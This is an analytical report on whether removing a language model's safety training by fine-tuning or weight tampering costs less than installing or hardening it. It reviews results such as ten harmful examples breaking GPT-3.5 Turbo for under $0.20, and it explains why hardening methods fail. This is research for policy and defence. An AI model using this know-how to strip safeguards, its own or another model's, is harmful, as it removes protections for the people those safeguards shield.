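# The cost of breaking and the cost of defending model alignment

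## What is being compared

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers intend. In practice, much of this is teaching the model to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of further training undoes those refusals, and many people conclude that breaking a model's alignment costs far less than building or defending it. This conclusion matters for deciding whether companies should publish powerful models and how much to trust safety training. But "cost" can mean several different quantities, and the comparison changes depending on which one is used.

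### How a model gets its safety behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and acquires most of its knowledge. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text.

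Safety training comes afterwards. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and of refusals, or they have people compare its answers and reward it for the kind they prefer. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can also use fine-tuning, with different examples. Low-rank fine-tuning takes much less memory and computing for either purpose, because it leaves the model's own numbers unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

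Bengio and colleagues describe the stage after pretraining as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive. The computing can cost little. They cite a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned one of its large models on reasoning examples from another for about $10,000. That training was for ability, not safety, but it suggests how much less fine-tuning can cost than pretraining.

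### Open weights, hosted models and tampering

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The host can add external safeguards by filtering requests and answers, monitoring use and closing accounts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists content filters and full control over access points among a host's tools. A company that publishes weights can ship a filter with them, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

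The distinction between the two kinds of model is not sharp, because some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the host trains a version of the model on them. This lets the customer change the weights without seeing them.

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its weights or the intermediate values it computes while working on an answer, or can leave the model unchanged and search for a prompt that gets past its refusals. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks against the same models, and their tampering attacks needed less computation than the best prompting attacks. Tampering also persists in the model and every copy of it, while a prompt has to work again on each new request.

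### The claim in its common form

The best-known figures are in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. It reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests, for less than $0.20. Ten examples were also enough for Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. A few months later CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned policymakers that users who hold the weights can reverse safety fine-tuning "at relative ease and low cost". *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim, arguing on theoretical grounds that fine-tuning undermines alignment more than it undermines pretraining, "potentially by orders of magnitude".

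These statements suggest the same conclusion, but they measure different things. The Stanford researchers report the cost of an attack but give no other cost to compare it with. CNAS calls the cost low without saying what it is low compared with. Ji and colleagues compare how quickly fine-tuning erodes a model's safety behaviour with how quickly it erodes what the model learned in pretraining. None of them compares the cost of removing refusals with the cost of training them in.

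### Four quantities called "cost"

Removal cost is the cost most people have in mind. Defining it requires deciding when the safety behaviour is gone and how to exclude attacks that merely wreck the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, does both. An automated judge rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is, and the average is the model's harmfulness score. An attack counts only if the model's result on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. The rule is needed because some models in the experiments received high harmfulness scores but had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful.

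Write M for the safe model and M′ for the model the attacker ends up with. H is the harmfulness score, A is general ability, and c(M → M′) is the cost of turning the one into the other. Then the removal cost is

R(M) = the lowest c(M → M′) for which H(M′) ≥ h and A(M′) ≥ (1 − d) × A(M)

where h is the harmfulness threshold and d the permitted loss of ability (0.1 for Hossain and colleagues). In words, it is the cheapest change that makes the model harmful enough while leaving it nearly as capable as before.

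*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a closely related definition that measures the attacker's budget in training steps. A model has weak resistance if crossing the harmfulness threshold takes at least a given number of steps, and strong resistance if no number of steps is enough. In the notation above, strong resistance means that R is infinite. Hossain and colleagues instead fix the search effort at 40 trial configurations for each pairing of model and attack and report the highest harmfulness score reached, so their scores do not convert directly into the effort needed to break a model's alignment.

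Installation cost starts from B, the model before safety training:

I(B) = the lowest c(B → M) for which H(M) ≤ s and A(M) ≥ (1 − d) × A(B)

Here s is the highest harmfulness score that still counts as safe. Restoration cost has the same form but starts from the tampered model:

S(M′) = the lowest c(M′ → M″) for which H(M″) ≤ s and A(M″) ≥ (1 − d) × A(M′)

The costs of installation and restoration may differ, since M′ has already been through safety training once and may carry traces of it. The original developer pays for installation, while restoration might be paid for by a company that has picked up a model from an untrusted source and wants to make it safe before using it. Restoration does not help against an attacker, who has no wish to make the model safe again.

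The last quantity is a ratio. Hardening is training meant to make safety behaviour survive tampering, and if M* is the hardened version of M, the hardening gain is

G = R(M*) / R(M)

A gain (G) of 1 means the hardening did nothing, and a gain of 100 means that removal now takes a hundred times the resources. G omits the resources the defender used, which may include more than compute. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also requires that a defended model keep its performance on harmless tasks, and lists as desirable that people can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes. If the defense reduces either, that is a further burden that G does not measure.

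Each cost compared here is the minimum needed to install or remove alignment, and nobody observes that minimum directly. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the cost of removal, because a cheaper attack may exist. A developer's spending is likewise only an upper limit on the cost of installation, and probably a loose one, because developers are not trying to find the cheapest way to make a model refuse. Researchers who attack models often are trying to do it cheaply, so comparing their best result with a developer's ordinary spending makes the gap look wider than it is.

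The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model and of the judge, so that quite different attacks can be compared on one scale. The proposal concerns prompting attacks, but the same unit works for training. The unit doesn't account for data or skill. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures. They show that step counts alone can mislead, since a model that withstands thousands of training steps seems robust even though running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether obtaining the training data is a serious obstacle.

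### Three asymmetries

With the quantities separated, the common claim splits into three.

One comparison is between installing alignment, I(B), and removing it, R(M), which is the literal meaning of "easier to break than to build". *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this by using the same six fine-tuning methods to remove safety behaviour from models and then put it back, although strictly the second step restores the behaviour rather than installing it for the first time. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that, inside the model, changes that release a withheld answer are more local than changes that assemble a coherent refusal. There are theoretical reasons to expect some gap between installing and removing, and reasons to doubt that it is always large.

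A separate comparison is between what a defender spends on hardening and how much that adds to the attacker's cost, R(M*) − R(M). This could favour the defender even where installing refusals costs more than removing them. Suppose that removal costs a quarter as much as installation, but that $10,000 of hardening raises the attacker's cost from $50 to $100,000. Most people would call that a good defence. Casper and colleagues doubt that strong resistance is attainable. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make removal "sufficiently onerous". If they are right, the value of hardening depends on how much it raises the attacker's cost.

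The attacker also has a separate advantage from moving second, which would exist even if each training step took both sides the same resources. The defender has to finish before release, and the attacker can then study the weights before choosing the data, method and training settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) treats control of the training settings and some training budget as part of any realistic description of the attacker. Many hardening methods simulate an attacker during training, so the defender has to guess what the real attacker will do. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tested four such methods on three families of tasks, using real attackers who differed from the simulated one in their harmful data, adaptation method or starting weights. Even simple differences substantially weakened the protection or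 defeated it completely.

This advantage depends on how a company releases its model. Only a company that hosts its model can respond after each attack it notices. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

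### An example with invented figures

The following numbers are made up, and serve only to show how much depends on the choice of comparison.

| Comparison | Defender's side | Attacker's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole safety budget against one attack | $5,000,000 | $50 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Installing basic refusals against removing them | $200 | $50 | 4 to 1 |

In the first row, a developer spends $5 million on safety, including staff, testing, filters, monitoring and human-rated examples covering hundreds of kinds of harm. An attacker downloads the weights and spends $10 on computing and $40 on examples to produce a model that complies with most harmful requests. In the second row, the same developer starts from the model as it was before safety training and trains it on refusal examples, bought at the same price per example the attacker paid, until its harmfulness score falls below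 the threshold. This costs $160 for examples and $40 for computing.

The second row is the like-for-like comparison. Both sides change the same model by the same method, pay the same prices, and stop once they reach a stated score. Neither side's figure includes research. The first row compares the defender's total cost with the attacker's marginal cost. The $5 million includes salaries and monitoring, while the $50 excludes the published research the attacker relied on and the pretraining that came free with the download. Adding pretraining to the defender's side would push the ratio into the millions, but pretraining did not produce the refusals, and the attacker wants to keep the capabilities it did produce.

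A fair objection to the second row is that developers don't sell models with only basic refusals. A usable model has to turn away a poisoner and still answer a nurse who asks about overdoses, and teaching it the difference takes far more than $200. The attacker's $50 removes that judgement along with everything else. Adding a limit on wrongly refused requests to the definition of installation cost would account for this and raise the ratio. The attacker has no corresponding standard to meet, so part of the asymmetry people notice is the ordinary difference between building something, which requires getting everything right, and breaking it, where any failure will do.

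The first row can still show a policymaker roughly how much protective spending stops working when a company publishes its weights. An attacker can avoid the filters and monitoring at no cost and remove the trained refusals for $50. The row also shows why a safety budget shouldn't be treated as a measure of security, since the developer could spend $10 million without raising the attacker's cost.

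When deciding whether to publish a model, though, the relevant comparison is between the cost of removing its refusals and what likely attackers can afford. Almost anyone can afford $50, whether the refusals cost $200 or $5 million to install. Once one person has paid for the removal and shared the modified model, others can download it without paying for the removal again. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

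The cost of removing safeguards also has a ceiling, which is falling. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which deals with biological misuse, argues that nobody will pay more to strip a model of its safeguards than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. It estimates that training costs fall by a factor of about 4.2 each year, combining better hardware (1.4 times more computing per dollar) with better algorithms (3 times less computing needed). If the cost of tampering falls at the same rate, a safeguard meant to keep removal above $10,000 for three years must cost about $700,000 to remove today. With the hardware gains alone, the figure is about $27,000. The post treats the faster rate as uncertain because progress in algorithms comes in jumps.

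## Theoretical arguments for and against the asymmetry

Four arguments lead people to expect that breaking a model's alignment costs less than defending it. Two are based on the positions of the attacker and the developer, and would apply to almost anything that people can copy and modify. The other two are based on what training does to a language model. The four arguments concern different costs, and the two about training give weaker support than they seem to for the claim that refusals cost less to remove than to install.

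### The attacker moves second

1. The developer of an open-weight model commits to its safeguards before release.
2. The attacker chooses a method and a budget afterwards.
3. Therefore, whatever amount of tampering the developer prepared for, the attacker can use more of it, or a different kind.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, conclude that a lasting defence cannot depend on "out-training the attacker". They surveyed fifteen hardening methods and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few steps. They then applied six of the methods to four open-weight models and kept fine-tuning the hardened models on harmful examples. In all 72 runs the harmfulness score was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. One method did keep the score low on one model, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became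 more harmful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which proposes a hardening method, concedes that such safeguards raise an attacker's initial costs but attackers can eventually get around them.

The advantage of moving second has a simple mathematical form. Let c(D, A) be the cost of removing the safeguards when the developer uses defence D and the attacker uses attack A. The developer wants this cost to be high and the attacker wants it low. For any costs at all,

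max over D of [min over A of c(D, A)] ≤ min over A of [max over D of c(D, A)]

The developer commits first on the left, and the attacker commits first on the right. As an invented example, suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence raises the cost of a different attack to $10,000 but leaves the other at $50. If the developer commits first, the attacker picks the cheaper attack and pays $50. If the attacker committed first, the developer could choose the matching defence, and the attacker would pay $10,000. Keeping the choice of defence secret would hardly help, because the attacker could spend $50 on each attack in turn.

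But the inequality doesn't determine the size of the attacker's advantage, which can be zero. If some defence makes every attack cost $1 million, the attacker pays $1 million whoever moves first. So any advantage the attacker gets from the order of moves doesn't imply that removal is cheap.

### The attacker needs only one method that works

1. People can modify a model in countless ways, by varying the data, the training objective and the length of training, or by editing weights without any training.
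2. A safeguard fails if any one affordable modification defeats it.
3. Therefore the developer has to withstand all of them, while the attacker has to find one.

Removal cost is defined as a minimum, so if prices stay the same, the lowest known cost for a given model can fall but not rise as researchers try new methods.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, work out what a guarantee would have to look like. Let τ(A) be the number of training updates that attack A needs before the model fits a set of harmful examples to a chosen standard. A guarantee is a number B, calculated from the released model, for which

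B ≤ the smallest τ(A) over every attack A in the family

A value of B that holds for one attack need not hold for another. Rosati and colleagues also show that two sets of weights can give identical answers to every question but fine-tune at different speeds. If the attacker can convert one into the other with little compute, a guarantee calculated from the model's answers has to hold for the weights that fine-tune faster. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently bypass any defence that works only by slowing the convergence of fine-tuning.

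Even if many attacks are possible, they might all share a resource-intensive step, such as obtaining scarce data. An attacker also wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence needs to prevent only one of the two. Some of the fifteen methods that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed try to stop the model learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn that behaviour but try to make its general ability collapse as it does. Whether defenders can make every attack resource-intensive enough is an empirical question, which Casper and colleagues consider open.

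### Safety training changes little of the model

1. Safety training alters only a small part of a model's behaviour, or of its weights.
2. A small alteration takes little training to reverse.
3. Therefore removal is cheap.

The best-known evidence for the first premise concerns the opening words of an answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used these probabilities to find where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. For each of 330 harmful requests they had a harmful answer already written. They gave both versions the request and the beginning of that answer, one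 token longer each time, and measured how far the two disagreed about what came next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions give to token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree completely. Suppose that at the first position the safety-trained version gives 98% to a word of refusal and the base version gives it 10%. The divergence is then about 2.2. If at the twentieth position they give some word 60% and 58%, it is below 0.001. (These percentages are invented.)

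In both models, the safety-trained version diverged from the base version much more over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how the models begin an answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version continued it much as the base version would.

A second experiment suggests why such a small change is enough. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with a standard refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model can learn in pretraining that text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training can then work simply by making the opening phrase likely. It also gives the model few chances to learn to abandon a harmful answer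 it has begun, because people who write example refusals begin them with the refusal, and a model that already opens with one seldom produces a harmful beginning.

Fine-tuning can reverse such a change quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training changed the first few tokens of the model's answers most.

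All this is good evidence that safety behaviour can be removed with little effort, but a shallow change should also take little effort to make. The experiment with refusal phrases comes close to installing basic safety behaviour with no training at all. Shallowness can therefore explain why an attacker spends so little compared with a developer's whole safety budget, but it gives no reason why removing a behaviour should take less effort than installing it.

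Refusals can also be made deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 safety examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, although less thoroughly in several cases, so depth probably doesn't fully explain why refusals are fragile. They also tried restricting how far fine-tuning could shift the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. With this restriction, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, instead of 88.9%. A host that sells fine-tuning could impose the restriction, but someone who has downloaded the weights could leave it out.

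More recent work complicates these arguments. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before committing to an answer. The effect of the training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that researchers can distinguish harmful answers more clearly the further the answer has gone, if they read the model's internal activations at the markers that normally open its turn. So a model can continue a harmful answer even while its activations indicate that it is harmful.

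Safety behaviour may also depend on only a few of a model's internal directions. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) recounts that early work tied refusal to a low-dimensional direction in the activations, and that later studies of newer models found more than one.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, take up a puzzle that this raises. If safety depends on d directions among n weights, a randomly chosen update has on average only a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million. Harmless fine-tuning, on mathematics problems for instance, should leave refusals almost untouched, yet it often weakens them. Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. It may start out at right angles to the safety directions and then bend into them. The drift grows at least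 as the square of training time t, and the damage grows as the square of the drift, so that

damage ≥ constant × λ × γ² × t⁴

where λ is how sharply safety falls off along those directions and γ is how strongly the new task bends the path towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by sixteen.

The result requires γ to be above zero and applies only early in training. Its simplest form also assumes that the released model performs its safety skills perfectly, though Springer and colleagues argue that weaker conditions are enough. The result concerns accidental damage. An attacker who trains on harmful examples pushes along the safety directions from the start and does not need the curve to reach them. Little in the derivation is specific to safety, so it would apply equally well to any finely tuned skill that depends on a few sensitive directions, including a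 harmful one.

### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues base their explanation of the asymmetry on the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a suitable code can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so the better a model predicts a dataset, the less space the dataset takes to store. They treat a trained model as a single code for all its training data.

1. Pretraining data vastly outnumber safety data.
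2. A code for the combined data fits the larger dataset closely, and small additions hardly disturb that fit.
3. Therefore a little further training damages the fit to the safety data far more than the fit to the pretraining data, and the model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour.

In their theorem D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small set of new examples. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

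dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data deteriorates roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak one much further.

An invented example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose half of the dubious requests in 1,000,000 pretraining examples are refused, as are all of those in 1,000 safety examples. The share of refusals in the combined data is 50.050%. Adding 100 harmful examples with no refusals lowers it to 50.045%. Each safety example then takes 0.00014 more bits to store. The space needed for a pretraining example changes by only about a thousandth of that, because the mixture already matched the pretraining data almost exactly. The 100 harmful examples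 have cancelled a tenth of the safety data's effect, though they amount to only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The theorem does not compare removing safety behaviour with installing it, but the same arithmetic can be used to do so. Bringing the share of refusals back to 50% would take 1,000 harmful examples, as many as the safety training used. If only 10% of the pretraining examples had been refusals, returning to that share would take 9,000. The factor of 1,000 is therefore a difference between safety data and pretraining data, and removing safety behaviour has no such advantage over installing it.

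The mixture also represents a real model poorly. It refuses barely more than half the time, whereas in the study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. Developers do safety training last and aim it at particular kinds of request, which gives it far more influence than its share of the data would suggest. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical weakness is a different assumption, that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution.

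Their experiments test two consequences. One, called "resistance", is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three datasets and saved three snapshots along the way. Then they trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward) and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the differences were often small. On the safety dataset the backward loss was between 0.3% and 17% lower, far short of orders of magnitude. Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so the earlier snapshots could account for part of the difference by giving simpler answers.

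"Rebound" means that a model with more safety training reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that grows with the distance from the pretrained state. Ji and colleagues also found stronger rebound in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. If that trend continues, safety behaviour will become more fragile as developers increase model size and pretraining.

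### Training has no preference for unsafe behaviour

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and it follows the same rule whether or not those examples are safe. If safety behaviour is easier to remove than to install, the reason must lie in the data, either in how much safe and unsafe data the model has seen or in what it had already learned in pretraining.

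Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give this objection a mathematical form. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version of their model the rebound force is

F = −a × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σ qᵢ²

Here a is the probability of an aligned answer, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of each next token within aligned and misaligned answers. A sum of squares is close to 1 when the answers are nearly all the same and small when they vary. For example, a model might refuse 95% of the time and have a sum of 0.1 for its harmful answers. If it nearly always uses the same refusal and the sum for refusals is 0.8, the force is about −0.76. If its refusals vary and the sum is 0.2, the force is about −0.19, a quarter as strong.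 Swapping "aligned" and "misaligned" changes only the sign, so if a model misbehaves 95% of the time in a uniform way, the pull towards behaving well is equally strong.

Huang and colleagues tested for elasticity in both directions. They trained base models on safe answers and then on harmful ones, and the rate of safe answers quickly fell back to where it had started. They also trained models on bad advice and then on correct advice, and the misbehaviour largely disappeared within a few steps. Ji and colleagues had reported the same elasticity in an appendix, for models trained on negative film reviews and then on positive ones. In each case the models moved back towards their starting point. Base models start out answering most harmful requests, but if a developer changed this in pretraining, elasticity might help keep the model safe.

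How quickly later training erodes safety also depends on the kind of safety data used. Huang and colleagues found that safety behaviour eroded faster in models that had learned one fixed refusal than in models that had learned refusals in many styles, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports attack success rates up to 10.33% higher for models whose safety data closely resembled the later fine-tuning data than for those whose data did not. A general bias towards unsafe behaviour would not explain either result.

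The evidence for symmetry has limits. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and their theory covers only fine-tuning on example answers with limited data. Rapid reversal in both directions doesn't establish that the costs are equal. The objection also doesn't address the order of moves or the coverage problem.

### Removing a refusal adds no knowledge

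Removing a model's refusals gets an attacker dangerous help with little effort only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. If it never learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure, it will give a willing but wrong answer, and the attacker will have to teach it the rest.

Rosati and colleagues use a toy model to show that this protection is less certain than it sounds. The model outputs a × x, where a is the trained parameter, x is either 1 or −1, and the correct output is x. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer, yet a single training update can set a to 1 and make every answer correct. A large model that lacks one dangerous fact may likewise have absorbed enough related science to learn it in a few training steps.

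However, their example counts training updates and assumes that the attacker already has correct examples to train on. For dangerous knowledge, those examples may be the hardest part to obtain. Russinovich leaves attackers who hold verified instructions out of the main analysis because they already have what the defence is meant to deny them. A model's lack of knowledge therefore protects best when correct examples are scarce and the model also lacks the background needed to learn from them.

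### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Hardened models withstand the budgets their designers tested and give way at larger ones | Removal cost stays out of attackers' reach however long they train |
| Coverage | The lowest known removal cost keeps falling as researchers try new attacks | It stays level under many independent attempts |
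| Thinness | Basic refusals are cheap both to install and to remove, and deeper safety training raises removal cost | Deeper training makes no difference to removal cost |
| Elasticity | Safety behaviour erodes faster in larger models and after more pretraining | Larger models are as hard to break as small ones, or harder |
| Symmetry | With comparable data, good and bad behaviour are about equally easy to install and remove | A large gap remains when data and methods match |
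| Missing knowledge | Removal costs much more where the model lacks both the dangerous knowledge and its groundwork | Attackers quickly recover the ability without supplying the knowledge |

Huang and colleagues also predict that restoring safety will take less training than installing it did. They found that even after a model's behaviour has returned to its starting level, the model still gives the earlier training examples a higher probability than the original base model did, and the difference generally grows with the length of the earlier training. A pull towards pretraining would not by itself explain this difference. These models also relearned the earlier behaviour faster. The same effect would help an attacker, because a model that someone has broken and then repaired should take less training to break again.

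## Experiments on what it costs to remove safety behaviour

Researchers have measured the cost of removing safety behaviour far more often than the cost of instilling it. In a typical experiment, they take a finished model with ordinary safety training, tamper with it, and test how readily it complies with harmful requests. Each successful attempt sets an upper limit on the cost of removal, and these limits have been low since 2023.

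### The ten-example result

The $0.20 figure in the Stanford policy brief comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave the models 330 different requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5.

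| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed nearly as much safety behaviour as training it on a hundred. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed more than ten before the effect levelled off, so the well-known figure of ten fits GPT-3.5 Turbo better. None of the test requests appeared in the training data. Stanford HAI concludes from this that the training taught the models no new behaviour and mostly exposed behaviour the guardrails had been suppressing. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the models more obedient, removed about as much safety behaviour as the harmful ones.

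Qi and colleagues also measured accidental damage by fine-tuning both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. For Llama, it rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Fine-tuning weakened some kinds of refusal more than others. Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest, perhaps because the original safety data covered those topics less well.

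One of their experiments bears on the asymmetry more directly, although they ran it to test a possible remedy that only a model's host can enforce. They mixed refusals into the 100 harmful examples before training GPT-3.5 Turbo. With no refusals, 91.8% of answers were harmful. The figure fell to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. An equal number of safe examples therefore cancelled most of the effect of the harmful ones, which is roughly what we would expect if both kinds of data have about equally strong effects. But GPT-3.5 Turbo already had extensive safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure what 100 refusals would do to a base model.

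Qi and colleagues stress a much larger imbalance, between the "thousands or millions" of data points used in safety tuning and the 100 or fewer in their attack. That compares a developer's whole safety effort with what one attacker needs for one more attack. Stanford HAI listed the asymmetry between encoding guardrails and removing them as a subject for further research.

### What the $0.20 left out

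The $0.20 was OpenAI's charge for the training run. It excluded the work of finding or writing the examples, which can cost more than the training. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) put the total for a similar job at under $245, about three-quarters of it for the data.

Computing has become a minor expense in removing safety behaviour. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed from hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of use of one specialised chip) in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. But most of these algorithms are general fine-tuning methods that also make refusals cheaper to install, so the trend is not evidence of a widening gap between the cost of installing refusals and the cost of removing them.

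Larger models cost more to tamper with, though not prohibitively. *Automated draft from LLL*, an automated news digest, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. One tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and it kept its core capabilities. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives the same price and dates the evaluation to April 2026. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the tester's time may well have been worth more than the computing.

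People disagree about whether removing safety behaviour is cheaper when a model's weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removal as "far cheaper and irreversible" in that case, while Stanford HAI found it just as easy and affordable on a hosted model. The 2023 results support Stanford HAI on price, since ten examples, at a cost of 20 cents, broke the hosted model more thoroughly than the one with public weights. MAIAM is right about irreversibility, because nobody can recall copies of the weights that have already been downloaded.

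### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The early experiments are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, data, judge and training settings. A model can also seem robust because the researchers trained it with poorly chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to address both problems by applying the same tests to every model and searching for the settings that do the most damage.

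They tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were base models and some had been through later training. Five were hardened versions of one Llama model, which on the whole did little better than the original. The nine kinds of tampering were:

- full and low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in French
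- three variants that combine harmful examples with prompting tricks
- an attack that alters the model's internal values while it is running
- full and low-rank fine-tuning on harmless passages from books

Each kind of fine-tuning used 1,350 examples. For each pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues ran their 40 trials and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost ability, which they measured with the MMLU-Pro test. For the attack on internal values, they used a single configuration that had worked in earlier research, because one run takes seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run.

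Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, and their worst cases fell between 0.86 and 0.90. These ranges are narrow for models from three companies. The models' scores before the attacks varied much more. The chat version of Mistral-7B already scored 0.64, so the attack added only 0.26 to its final score of 0.90.

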